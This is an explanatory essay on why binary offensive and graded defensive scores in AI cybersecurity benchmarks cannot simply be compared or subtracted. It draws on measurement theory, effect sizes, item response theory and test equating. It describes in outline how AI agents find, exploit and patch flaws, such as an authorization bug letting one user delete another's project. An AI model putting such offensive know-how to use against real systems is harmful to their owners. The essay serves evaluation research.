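# Comparing binary offensive scores with graded defensive scores in AI capability tests

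## How attack and defense tasks are scored, and what uplift means

Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks for measuring what an AI system can do. Some cybersecurity benchmarks test attack tasks, such as breaking into a server, and others test defense tasks, such as repairing the flaw that let the intruder in. Attack benchmarks usually report a binary score, which records only whether an exploit (an input or script that takes advantage of a flaw) worked. Defense benchmarks often report a graded score, which can fall between failure and full success, such as partial credit, contest points or a reviewer's rating. To judge whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, a reader might compare the two scores or subtract one from the other. Whether that makes sense depends first on what each grader checked.

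### One flaw, three tasks

Lunary is a commercial platform for developers who build AI applications. One version of its code lacked a permission check, so a logged-in user could delete someone else's project. An outsider reported the flaw through a bug bounty program, in which organizations pay for such reports. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) turned this flaw into three tasks for AI agents, which are language models that can run commands, read the results and try again.

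In the Detect task, the agent receives the code, a running copy of the server and logins for two users, but no information about the flaw. It must find a flaw and write an exploit for it. The grader runs that exploit on the flawed version, where it must succeed, and on repaired versions, where it must fail at least once. The runs on repaired code tie the success to a particular flaw. An exploit can also pass by breaking a health check, for instance by taking the server down. The successful Lunary submission that Zhang and colleagues print came from an easier variant, in which the agent also had the category of weakness and the bug report's title, which nearly reveals the flaw.

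In the Exploit task, the agent gets a description of the flaw, the attacker's login, and the identifier of the victim's project. The grader checks whether the project is gone from the database, then repeats the attack on repaired code, where the project must remain.

In the Patch task, the agent reads the same kind of description and has to change the code. One successful agent added a single condition to the database command, so that the command deletes a project only if it belongs to the user's organization. The grader restarts the software with the new code, tests whether logins, registration and ordinary project handling still work, and replays a prepared exploit. The patch passes if the tests succeed and the exploit fails.

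All three graders return pass or fail, and the success rate is the share of the benchmark's 40 flaws on which the agent passes. OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI, running the 2025 model o3-high, passed 5 Detect tasks (12.5%), 19 Exploit tasks (47.5%) and 36 Patch tasks (90%). Some of this spread comes from how much information the agent has, since the Detect agent has to search some 70,000 lines of Lunary code while the Patch agent knows what to look for. The spread also comes partly from differences in the endpoint, the exact condition that counts as success.

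### The scoring formats

The simplest score is a success rate, such as 47.5% for passing 19 of 40 tasks. This rate also depends on how many attempts are allowed. The BountyBench agents had up to three attempts at each task and needed only one to succeed, a measure called pass@3 (or pass@k for k attempts).

Partial credit splits a task into steps and counts the steps completed. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) does this for attacks on V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Its 16 steps, called flags, start with reaching the flawed code and end with running the attacker's own code. An agent that reaches the flaw and crashes the program can earn 5 of the 16 flags, or 31%. The same run would count as a complete success on a benchmark that only requires a crash, and as a failure on one that requires code execution.

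Detection needs a different pair of numbers, because a detector can miss real flaws and can also report flaws that do not exist. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that the detector reports. *Agent Audit* (2026) describes a scanner that found 40 of the 42 known flaws in its test set and raised 6 false alarms. Its precision is 40/46, or 87%, and its recall 40/42, or 95%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

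F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This scanner has an F1 of 0.909. Semgrep, an existing code scanner, raised no false alarms on the same set but found only 10 flaws, so it has perfect precision, 24% recall and an F1 of 0.385.

Recall alone is easy to inflate. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026), which scores agents on the files they name as vulnerable, uses F1 partly for this reason. The Lunary flaw is in one of about 530 files. An agent that named all of them would have 100% recall and an F1 below 0.004.

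Points give each kind of result a weight. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that the US defense research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, an input that proved a flaw earned up to 2 points and a valid patch up to 6. Both values fell to half by the deadline, according to the scoring rules in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025), so a patch submitted halfway through the window earned 4.5. In *SoK*, a study of the contest, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain the weights in terms of developers' time, because a patch solves the problem while a proof only shows that one exists. Wrong submissions lowered the score, and a team with half its submissions correct on a challenge lost 6% of its points for that challenge.

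A reviewer rating is a person's or model's judgment on a fixed scale. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents examine the disk of a hacked server, report what the intruder had done and plan the cleanup. Three language models then rated each item from 0 to 3 for detection and from 0 to 2 for the planned remedy. Ratings of 3, 2 and 2 on one detection item would average 2.33 out of 3, or 78%. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 79.0% on detection and 65.7% on planning, although Opus 4.7 was also one of the three judges. No agent found and fixed everything on any of the ten servers, so a binary score that required this would have been zero for every agent.

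Pairing binary scores with attack and graded scores with defense is mostly a habit. ExploitBench uses graded scores for attack, and the BountyBench Patch task, which tests defense, is pass or fail. But attack and defense differ in a deeper way that changing the score format does not remove.

### Why a patch needs more evidence than an exploit

A working exploit, such as a request from one user that deletes another user's project, proves that the attack is possible, whatever later tests show. A patch for this flaw is correct only if no request can delete another user's project and every legitimate request still works, so replaying one exploit checks only one case. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) describes offensive success, but not defensive success, as "self-certifying". However, an exploit proves only the effect it produces, such as a crash.

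A patch can block a known exploit but leave the underlying flaw in place for years. In 2016, developers of the Java library plexus-utils changed how it unpacks archives to stop malicious ones from writing files outside the target folder. Their fix checked that each file's path began with the folder's path. But the name of a neighboring folder called "target_EVIL" also begins with "target", so files could still escape into it until a second fix in 2025. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to motivate a system in which one agent patches a program and another attacks the patched version. Across 101 known vulnerabilities, the attacking agent found a different working exploit in 41% of runs after the patch had blocked the original one.

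Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, applied two checks to the same patches. On 112 historical bugs, patches by Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the known exploit in 90.2% of cases and passed the tests that the original developers had written for their own fix in 60.7%. About one in three patches that stopped the exploit failed the developers' tests.

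Some of these failures leave no security hole. In one example, a PHP function crashed when it received certain mixtures of input types. A patch that rejects all mixtures stops the crash, but it also refuses calls that PHP is supposed to accept. The developers' tests therefore measure more than security, and 60.7% is not an estimate of how many programs ended up secure.

An expert who reconstructs the cause of a flaw can usually tell a real repair from a superficial one. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) notes that this takes too much labor for existing backlogs, so benchmarks replay exploits and run tests instead. The 90% for Codex CLI is based on checks of that kind. Zhang and colleagues, in BountyBench, concede that a passing patch may break other code or leave the flaw partly open, because people wrote a limited number of tests and exploits. Such lenient checks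 raise the defense score but not the attack score when the grader observes the damage directly.

### What uplift means

None of the figures so far is an uplift. Uplift is the change in performance that access to an AI system causes, compared with a stated baseline without it:

uplift = performance with AI − performance without AI

If 20% of novices complete a task with ordinary tools and 35% complete it when they also have an AI assistant, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer a ratio, which here would be 1.75. A rise from 2% to 17% is also 15 points, but its ratio is 8.5. If people succeed only with AI, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning sign of a new capability. Below, uplift means the difference unless a source uses the ratio.

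Measuring uplift requires a carefully chosen baseline. People without an AI assistant still have search engines, documentation and existing software, so a comparison that takes these away exaggerates what AI adds. The right comparison also depends on who the people are and what they are trying to do. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls uplift "not well defined" and argues that its definition should follow from an explicit threat model. For a lone, low-skilled actor, uplift might mean finishing a laboratory protocol with poor supplies and no new equipment, which would be the wrong test for a well-funded team.

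Organizations also use the word "uplift" differently, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). The research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance from AI access, while the UK's AI safety institute associates the word with harmful tasks carried out by bad actors. OpenAI seldom uses the word but has applied it to the improvement of one model version over another, with no people involved.

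The last usage blurs the distinction between human uplift, which compares people who have AI with people who do not, and autonomous performance, which is what the AI system achieves by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. The AI-alone condition helps to show whether the person using AI contributed anything or merely passed on the model's answer.

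Most security benchmarks run only the AI-alone condition, as do the three Lunary tasks. The 90% on Patch is therefore an autonomous result, and it does not show how many of the 40 flaws a programmer would have fixed unaided. Some benchmarks include a different kind of baseline. In SecRespond, a conventional scanner scored 2.1% on detecting the mechanisms an intruder leaves behind to regain access, against 67.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. That difference is a gain over older software. Measuring how much the model would help an incident responder who already has that scanner would take a trial with people.

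### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that AI scores higher at defense than attack is the easiest to support, because it needs only two scores. BountyBench reports this result for three coding agents, including Codex CLI with o3-high, which scored 90% on Patch and 47.5% on Exploit. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same model with their own simpler set of tools, it scored 35% on Patch and 37.5% on Exploit. For this model, the defensive advantage depended on the tools it was given.

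The claim is even shakier when the scores come from different benchmarks. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lists the best results on eleven benchmarks in a single column headed "Performance (%)". The result for AutoPenBench, an attack benchmark, is 54.5%. The two results for patching are 22.3% and 78.8%, and the higher one comes from a benchmark of general software repair. AI can therefore appear better or worse at defense than at attack, depending on which patching result a reader uses.

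"AI improved defense more than attack" is a claim about uplift, so it needs baseline scores without AI for both attack and defense. In an invented example, professionals without AI patch 85% of a set of flaws and exploit 10% of them, and with AI they patch 95% and exploit 50%. Defense scores higher both with and without AI, but attack gains 40 points while defense gains 10. Comparing these gains assumes that a point of patching and a point of exploitation represent the same amount of improvement, which requires a common scale.

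Claiming that the net effect favors defenders requires subtracting offensive uplift from defensive uplift, which in turn requires an exchange rate, such as how many prevented break-ins one additional patch is worth. The net effect also depends on how often each side acts. An attacker who tries 10,000 targets and succeeds on 1% of them breaks into 100. Zhuo and colleagues use this arithmetic to argue that cheap, repeated attempts can be profitable even when most fail, and they cite earlier predictions that AI agents will help attackers more than defenders. Scale can also help defenders, since one good patch to a shared library protects every user who installs it. A success rate on 40 flaws doesn't include the number of targets an attacker will try or the number of users who will install the patch.

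## What a common scale requires, and what the conversion formulas assume

Psychologists faced the problem of comparing unlike gains long before AI benchmarks existed. They wanted to add and subtract numbers for loudness, memory and intelligence, but didn't know what one unit of each was.

### What each type of scale permits

In 1932 a British scientific committee began debating whether human sensation could be measured, and after seven years its members still disagreed. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, argued that they disagreed about what "measurement" means, and proposed four types of scale.

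A nominal scale uses numbers only as labels, like the numbers on football shirts. An ordinal scale ranks things. Harder minerals get higher numbers on the hardness scale, but the step from 3 to 4 may not equal the step from 8 to 9. An interval scale has equal steps and an arbitrary zero. Warming from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same change as warming from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length, has equal steps and a true zero, so one object can be twice as long as another.

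Stevens defined each type of scale by the changes to its numbers that leave their information intact. An ordinal scale allows any change that keeps the order. An interval scale allows only changes of unit and zero point, and a ratio scale allows only changes of unit. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) restates the resulting rule, which is to use only statistics that stay the same when one legitimate set of numbers replaces another.

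Averages of ratings can break this rule. Suppose a judge rates two incident reports on two items each, using a scale from 0 to 3. Report A gets 2 and 2, and report B gets 3 and 0, so A has the higher average, 2.0 against 1.5. Relabeling the top grade from 3 to 5 keeps the grades in order but raises B's average to 2.5, above A's.

Stevens allowed such averages because they often lead to useful results, but he warned that they are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to letting his scale types determine the choice of statistics. Even so, relabeling is a quick way to check whether a conclusion depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

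Ranking AI models by their attack scores requires only an ordinal scale, but comparing the sizes of two gains on the same attack test requires an interval scale, which has equal steps. Comparing an attack gain with a defense gain also requires that both scales measure the same quantity. Celsius can be converted to Fahrenheit because both measure temperature, but no formula converts kilograms to degrees Celsius, even though both scales have equal steps.

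### Where AI test scores fall

A success rate such as 19 of 40 is both a count of solved tasks and a test score used to measure skill. A table in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, which follows a 1959 version of Stevens's scheme, lists counts as a ratio scale and raw test scores as an ordinal one. An agent that solves 36 tasks has solved nearly twice as many as one that solves 19, but the scores can only rank the two agents by skill, because nobody knows whether the skill needed to go from 19 to 20 equals the skill needed to go from 35 to 36. An agent that scores zero has solved nothing, but it may still have considerable skill and have met only hard tasks.

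The choice of tasks changes the ratio and difference between two agents' success rates, even when the agents stay the same. Suppose one agent solves 10 of 40 tasks and another solves 20. The second has twice the success rate and leads by 25 points. If the benchmark's designers add 40 easy tasks that both agents solve, the rates become 62.5% and 75%, so the lead falls to 12.5 points and the ratio to 1.2. If they add easy tasks only to the defense half of a benchmark, gains in defense will look smaller just because of the added tasks.

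Partial credit can also be a count but only an ordinal measure of skill. ExploitBench, the benchmark of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, has 16 flags, but moving from the fifth to the sixth may take far less skill than moving from the fifteenth to the sixteenth. Reviewer ratings are ordinal unless someone has shown that the grades are evenly spaced.

Precision has a true zero but depends on how much clean code the test contains. A scanner that flags 90% of flawed files and 5% of clean ones has a precision of 95% on 100 flawed and 100 clean files. On 100 flawed and 10,000 clean files, its precision drops to 15%, while its recall stays at 90%.

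### One pair of gains, seven measures

Statisticians have many formulas for expressing a gain. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 5% to 15% on attack tasks and from 60% to 75% on defense tasks. In the table below, p0 is the rate without AI and p1 is the rate with it. The word "risk" comes from medicine and here means the success rate.

| Measure | Formula | Attack | Defense | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
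| Risk difference | p1 − p0 | 10 points | 15 points | Defense |
| Risk ratio | p1 / p0 | 3.0 | 1.25 | Attack |
| Share of failures removed | (p1 − p0) / (1 − p0) | 10.5% | 37.5% | Defense |
| Odds ratio (OR) | [p1 / (1 − p1)] / [p0 / (1 − p0)] | 3.4 | 2.0 | Attack |
| Cohen's h | 2 arcsin √p1 − 2 arcsin √p0 | 0.34 | 0.32 | Attack, barely |
| Converted d | ln(OR) × √3 / π | 0.67 | 0.38 | Attack |
| Probability of superiority | 0.5 + (p1 − p0) / 2 | 55% | 57.5% | Defense |

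All seven rows describe the same four success rates, but which side gained more varies by row because what counts as an equal gain depends on the measure. This is an apparent asymmetry, a gap that changes sign under another reasonable metric.

The risk difference treats a one-percentage-point change the same whatever the starting rate. In *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, guidance for reviewers of medical trials, Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) point out that a rise from 58% to 60% may be trivial while a rise from 1% to 3% may be important. They still find differences particularly useful for weighing benefits against harms, because differences translate into numbers of events. With 1,000 attempts on each side, AI in this example adds 100 successful attacks and 150 successful defenses. Those counts are right if the test tasks resemble real ones and both sides make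 the same number of attempts.

On the risk ratio, two gains are equal if they multiply the starting rates by the same factor, which favors whichever side starts lower. A rate of 60% can rise by a factor of at most 1.67, while a rate of 5% could rise twentyfold. Counting failures instead of successes also reverses the result. Attack failures fall from 95% to 85%, a ratio of 0.89, and defense failures fall from 40% to 25%, a ratio of 0.63, so by this measure defense improved more. Higgins and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, counting the less common state. Here that would mean counting successes for attack and failures for defense, so the two ratios would no longer describe the same kind of event.

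The odds ratio avoids this problem. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so swapping success and failure inverts the odds ratio. But it relies on the strong assumption that doubling the odds is the same achievement at any starting point. Doubling the odds takes defense from 60% to 75% and would take attack from 5% to only 9.5%. If AI doubled the odds on both sides, defense would gain 15 percentage points and attack 4.5, and a reader comparing these gains would see a large defensive advantage. The handbook of Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, makes the general point that equal odds ratios produce unequal differences whenever the baselines differ.

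Cohen's h stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a given value of h is about equally easy to detect statistically at any baseline. That makes it useful for deciding how many tasks to run. But equally detectable gains may not reflect equal improvements in skill, so the near-tie in the table does not show that AI helped both sides equally.

### Converting between binary and graded results

For graded scores the usual measure is the standardized mean difference, often written d:

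d = (mean with AI − mean without AI) / standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how widely scores vary between test-takers. Dividing a gain by the standard deviation gives d, so a gain of 6 rating points is a d of 0.5 if the standard deviation is 12, and 0.25 if it is 24. Higgins and colleagues caution that this method treats differences in spread between studies as differences between measuring scales. If one study recruited a more varied group of people, the same real improvement gives a smaller d in that study.

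The converted d in the table appears to put binary and graded results on a common scale. The conversion formula, which Cochrane's handbook takes from Chinn (2000), assumes that each attempt has a hidden graded score and passes if that score clears a fixed cut-off. It also assumes that the hidden scores follow a logistic distribution, a bell shape with slightly heavy tails, and vary equally with and without AI. Under these assumptions, multiplying the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by √3/π, or 0.5513, gives the standardized mean difference.

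The formula multiplies every log odds ratio by the same constant, so it cannot change a conclusion drawn from the odds ratio. Its values also depend on the assumed shape of the hidden scores. Chen, Cohen and Chen matched odds ratios to differences on a normal distribution instead and found that, at a baseline of 1%, an odds ratio of 3.47 corresponds to a d of 0.5. The logistic formula converts the same odds ratio to 0.69. The normal and logistic distributions differ most in their tails, where an attack success rate near 1% lies.

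Similarly, the probability of superiority, the chance that a random attempt with AI beats a random attempt without it, can rank attack and defense in opposite orders depending on how it is calculated. On binary results most pairs tie, and counting each tie as half a win gives 55% for attack and 57.5% for defense. Assuming normally distributed hidden scores, with equal spread and a fixed cut-off, instead gives about 67% for attack and 62% for defense.

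Cochrane's handbook offers the d conversion for one situation, when studies measure the same outcome but report it differently. For example, some trials of a depression treatment report average scores on a depression scale, while others report the percentage of patients above a cut-off. The AI equivalent would be two tests of the same kind of exploit, one reporting flags and the other successes. An exploit test and a patch test measure different outcomes, even after their scores are converted.

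The handbook accepts pooling unlike results when the question is broad enough to cover them, and a defender of the conversion might cite this. An analyst could reasonably pool attack and defense results to estimate how much AI improves security work on average. But netting subtracts one from the other, so it depends directly on comparing unlike things.

### Which comparisons survive a change of scale

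Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, examined what researchers can conclude from test scores whose relation to the underlying quantity is unknown. In his example of a memory experiment, people try to recall items after 5 or 20 seconds under two study conditions, and recall falls further in one condition than in the other. This is a statistical interaction, because the effect of waiting depends on the condition. A researcher might conclude that people forget faster in the condition with the larger drop.

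Loftus drew four possible curves linking the quality of the stored information to the chance of a correct answer. On all four, better information means better recall. With a straight line and with a mildly bent curve, the faster of the two rates of forgetting stays faster. With a more strongly bent curve the rates become equal, and with the fourth curve their order reverses. We cannot tell from the recall data alone which curve is right.

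Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an everyday example borrowed from Loftus. On a 100-kilometer trip, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but the same 10 km/h increase from 60 to 70 saves only about 14. Researchers often notice such distortions when scores approach 0% or 100%, but Wagenmakers and colleagues show that they can occur anywhere on a nonlinear curve. In a standard model of decision making, cutting a response time from 350 to 300 milliseconds takes a much larger improvement in processing than cutting it from 650 to 600.

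The comparison of attack's rise from 5% to 15% with defense's rise from 60% to 75% is an interaction of this kind. Defense gains more in percentage points and attack gains more in log odds, so some intermediate scale makes the two gains equal. The data therefore show that both success rates rose, which holds on any scale that preserves order, but not which underlying ability grew more. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) extends the argument, concluding that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two comparison is always uninterpretable. In this example, the effects are the gap between attack and defense, the average benefit of AI, and the difference between AI's benefits to attack and to defense, which is the smallest of the three.

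Loftus shows that no order-preserving rescaling can undo a crossover, in which the order of two conditions reverses. In BountyBench, for example, replacing the benchmark's own tools with Codex CLI raised o3-high's Exploit score from 37.5% to 47.5% and its Patch score from 35% to 90%. Patch started lower and ended higher, so on any scale that applies to both tasks, Codex CLI helped patching more.

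The crossover depends on a single task, though, because 37.5% of the 40 flaws is 15 successes and 35% is 14. Loftus notes that a sample can show a crossover that does not exist in the population.

He also assumes that one curve links all four scores to the same underlying quantity. That is reasonable when every score is a recall rate from the same experiment, but attack and defense scores come from different graders and may each need their own curve. If stricter patch tests had lowered the patch scores from 35% and 90% to 10% and 45%, exploit scores would be higher under both sets of tools, with no crossover.

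If each score can have its own transformation, only the direction of each change is preserved. A claim that AI helped defense more than attack would hold on every pair of scales if defense rose while attack stayed flat or fell. When both rise, as they usually do when people or agents get better tools, the scores alone cannot show which rose more, and testing more AI models does not help. Loftus describes a check called double cancellation that can prove an interaction is real without a crossover, but it needs at least three levels of each factor, and attack and defense are only two levels of one factor.

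### Tests that register improvement unequally

Even if AI improved both abilities equally, two tests could show different gains because one is more sensitive to improvement. Chapman and Chapman (*Psychological Bulletin*, 1973) found this problem in research on schizophrenia. Patients did worse than healthy people on almost every task, so researchers tried to identify specific deficits by looking for the tasks on which patients did especially badly. But a more reliable test separates stronger from weaker test-takers more sharply, so it will show a larger deficit even if the patients are equally impaired at everything.

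Chapman and Chapman (1984), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, add that the largest gaps tend to appear on tests with many items of medium difficulty. Items that nearly everyone passes or nearly everyone fails leave little room for a difference. Chapman and Chapman report that a "surprisingly large number" of published findings were artifacts of this kind.

For AI, the two groups could be an older and a newer model. If the patching tasks are moderately difficult and most of the exploits are too hard for both models, a general improvement will look like an improvement in defense alone. When a later model can solve some of the hard exploits, the same benchmark may show a jump in attack scores while patching scores approach their maximum. Neither result would mean that progress had favored offense or defense.

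Chapman and Chapman propose matching the two tests on reliability and difficulty, using healthy people as the reference group. Security researchers could use professionals working without AI as their reference group and choose exploits and patches that the same share of them complete. However, if attack is really harder than defense, matching hides that difference. Matched tests can show whether AI changes the pattern found among professionals, but not whether a typical exploit is harder than a typical patch.

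### Item response theory

Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimates the properties of each question together with the ability of each test-taker. In the common two-parameter version, the chance of passing an item is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which the chance of passing is 50%. The discrimination, a, determines how steeply the chance rises around that point.

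The formula shows how large Chapman and Chapman's effect can be. If a model's ability rises from 0 to 1 and every item has a difficulty of 0.5, its success rate rises from 27% to 73% on a test whose items have a discrimination of 2, a gain of 46 points. On a test whose items have a discrimination of 0.5, the same improvement raises the success rate from 44% to 56%, a gain of 12 points.

If all items in a test are alike, the gain in ability equals ln(OR) / a, where OR is the odds ratio and a is the items' discrimination. Odds ratios from two such tests are therefore comparable when both tests have the same discrimination. With a discrimination of 1 on both tests, the gains in the table above become 1.21 for attack and 0.69 for defense. If the attack items have a discrimination of 2, the attack gain drops to 0.60, which is below the defense gain.

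Differences of that size are common. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, which test, for example, whether a model refuses harmful requests. Within every benchmark, the most discriminating items were about ten times as discriminating as the least. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) found that whole benchmarks differ too. In BoolQ and HellaSwag, two older tests of reading and common sense, the items are very similar and each gives little information about ability. The items in ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, vary more and separate models much better.

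Extensions of the theory handle graded scores. In the graded response model, which Samejima published in 1969, each score k has its own difficulty, and the chance of reaching at least that score is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b_k)))

In Masters's partial credit model (1982), the log odds of scoring k rather than k − 1 on a graded item are θ − δ_k, where θ is ability and δ_k is the difficulty of that step. In ExploitBench, reaching the flawed code would be an easy step and running the attacker's own code a hard one. A pass-or-fail item is a graded item with only one step, so these models can put binary and graded results on one ability scale, provided that the same ability produces both. Fitting them does not establish that attack and defense depend on the same ability.

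The models also assume that, for a test-taker of known ability, the result on one item does not help predict the result on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which applies the theory to logic tasks, warns that this assumption can be a problem for AI benchmarks. The assumption fails for the flags of a single exploit, because an agent that never reaches the flaw cannot exploit it. An analyst would have to treat the whole exploit as one graded item.

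### One ability or two

Offensive and defensive scores could share a scale only if both measured the same ability, and researchers can test whether they do. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran this kind of test on eight safety benchmarks and found that they did not all measure one ability. One common factor explained 47% of the variation in estimated abilities and fit the data poorly. Three factors explained 77%: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a higher score on one benchmark went with a lower score on another.

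By contrast, *Item Response Scaling Laws* reports that most of the general capability benchmarks it used for newly trained models share a strongly aligned ability. Attack and defense in cybersecurity could resemble either case. Both require reading code and understanding how it fails, which suggests a large shared component. But an exploit needs only one path that works, while a patch must fix the flaw without breaking anything else.

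Settling the matter would take many models, each tested on both kinds of task. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had far more models than most security benchmarks do, and their estimates were still unstable at first. They split the models in half and picked the 25 items that best discriminated among the models in one half. On one benchmark, those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other half. Adding statistical assumptions that pull extreme estimates toward typical values raised this to 68%. An analysis with ten agents would depend heavily on such assumptions.

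Even a very high correlation between two scores would not give them a common unit. Taller people tend to be heavier, but subtracting height from weight is meaningless. Abilities in item response theory have no natural unit either. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted each benchmark separately and set the scale by assuming that abilities have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An ability of 1 on two such benchmarks therefore means a similar standing among the tested models, not an equal amount of skill.

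### Equating attack and defense tests

Test equating is the procedure that lets an exam board treat scores from this year's paper and last year's as interchangeable. It requires that both papers measure the same ability about equally reliably. It also needs a link between them, either common items that appear on both papers or common test-takers who sit both. In its simplest form, linear equating, a score x on one paper becomes a score y on the other:

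y = mean_Y + (SD_Y / SD_X) × (x − mean_X)

SD is the standard deviation of the scores on each paper.

Attack and defense tests can have common test-takers, because the same AI models can take both. They do not have common items, because even when a benchmark uses the same flaw for an exploit task and a patch task, exploiting the flaw and repairing it are different items. It is unknown whether the two tests measure the same ability. If they don't, the formula still produces numbers, but these only match scores by the test-takers' relative standing. US colleges use tables of this kind to compare applicants who took the SAT with those who took the ACT, matching scores that are equally rare among students.

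Matching standings works poorly for measuring uplift, because the unit is the spread of whichever models the analyst included. Suppose a group of older models averages 5% on attack and 60% on defense, and a new model scores 15% and 75%. If the older models have a standard deviation of 5 points on attack and 20 on defense, the new model is 2 standard deviations ahead on attack and 0.75 ahead on defense. If the standard deviation is 10 points on both, the new model is 1 ahead on attack and 1.5 ahead on defense. If the analyst matches the tests on the full set of models, old and new, the average and spread become equal on both tests by construction, so the analyst cannot detect that AI in general has become better at one than at the other.

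A direct contest offers a way around this. Item response theory places test-takers and items on one line, and in a contest the defended system is the attacker's test item. Better attack raises the attacker's ability, θ, and better defense raises the system's difficulty, b. Suppose attackers without AI break into 20% of a set of systems, and attackers with AI break into 50%. Defenders then use AI to harden the systems, and the AI-equipped attackers' rate falls to 30%. In log odds, attack gained 1.39 and defense gained 0.85, and the two can be subtracted because both describe the same event, a break-in. The plain rates also show the net result for these systems, a rise from 20% to 30%. This kind of test measures only whether defenders keep intruders out, so a repair that stops the attack but breaks the customer's software would still raise the defender's score.

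## How thresholds, retries and partial credit change the apparent gap

Most benchmarks score attack and defense separately, whereas a direct contest judges both sides by the same outcome. Benchmark designers decide for each side how good a result has to be, how many attempts an agent gets and whether unfinished work earns credit. These decisions can create, hide or reverse a gap even if the agents do nothing differently.

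### Strict and lenient thresholds

Suppose that the quality of people's work on a task follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that access to AI improves everyone's work by half a standard deviation. If a grader passes every result above a cut-off c, then

success rate = 1 − Φ((c − μ) / σ)

where μ is the average quality, σ is the standard deviation, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. This is the same idea of a hidden score and a cut-off that underlies the converted d, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, defines binary benchmark scores in this way too. The table gives the results for four cut-offs, measured from the average without AI.

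| Cut-off | Success without AI | Success with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation below average | 84.1% | 93.3% | 9 points |
| At the average | 50.0% | 69.1% | 19 points |
| 1 standard deviation above | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15 points |
| 2 standard deviations above | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4 points |

People improve by the same amount in every row. But if an attack benchmark uses the strictest cut-off and a defense benchmark uses the average score, AI appears to add 4 points to attack and 19 to defense. If the scoring methods are swapped, the 19-point gain appears in attack instead.

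In practice, a stricter threshold often means a different endpoint. When the security company Irregular tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, the model found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and wrote an exploit that ran its own code inside the affected process. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* explains that the test setup switched off the browser's sandbox, which confines such code. A complete attack on an ordinary browser would also have to escape the sandbox. The exploit therefore succeeds if the endpoint is running code in that process, but not if it is taking over a normally configured browser.

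### Conditions that must all hold

A good patch has to stop the known exploit, keep the software working and fix the flaw everywhere it occurs. Suppose an agent meets each of these three conditions 80% of the time, independently of the others. A grader who gives a third of the credit for each condition reports an average score of 80%, while one who requires all three reports 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

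The choice of grader also affects how much progress a test shows. If the agent improves to 90% on each condition, its partial-credit score rises by 10 points, while its full-success rate rises by 22 points to 73%. An attack test with partial credit and a defense test without it would then show defense gaining about twice as much from the same improvement.

Partial credit alone doesn't determine the full success rate, because the conditions may not be independent. An agent that meets each of three conditions in 80% of runs has a full success rate of 80% if it fails all three in the same runs, but only 40% if every failure falls in a different run.

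### One success in four, or four out of four

Retries have a similar effect. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of success on all k attempts = p^k

An agent that succeeds on 60% of attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts and a 13% chance of succeeding in all four. A report that used the "any of four" rule for attack and the "all four" rule for defense would show an 84-point gap between two equally skilled agents.

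"Any of four" suits an attacker who can fail unnoticed and with little consequence, for instance by trying exploits on a private copy of the software. If a failed attempt sets off an alarm and the defenders respond, the success rate on a single attempt is more relevant. A defender can benefit from retries too, but only with a reliable way to tell which of the four patches is correct. Otherwise someone has to pick one, and a benchmark that counts the best of four overstates what the defender gets. "All four" suits a defender who needs the agent to succeed every time, such as a team that has to keep its server secure in every round of an Attack/Defense contest.

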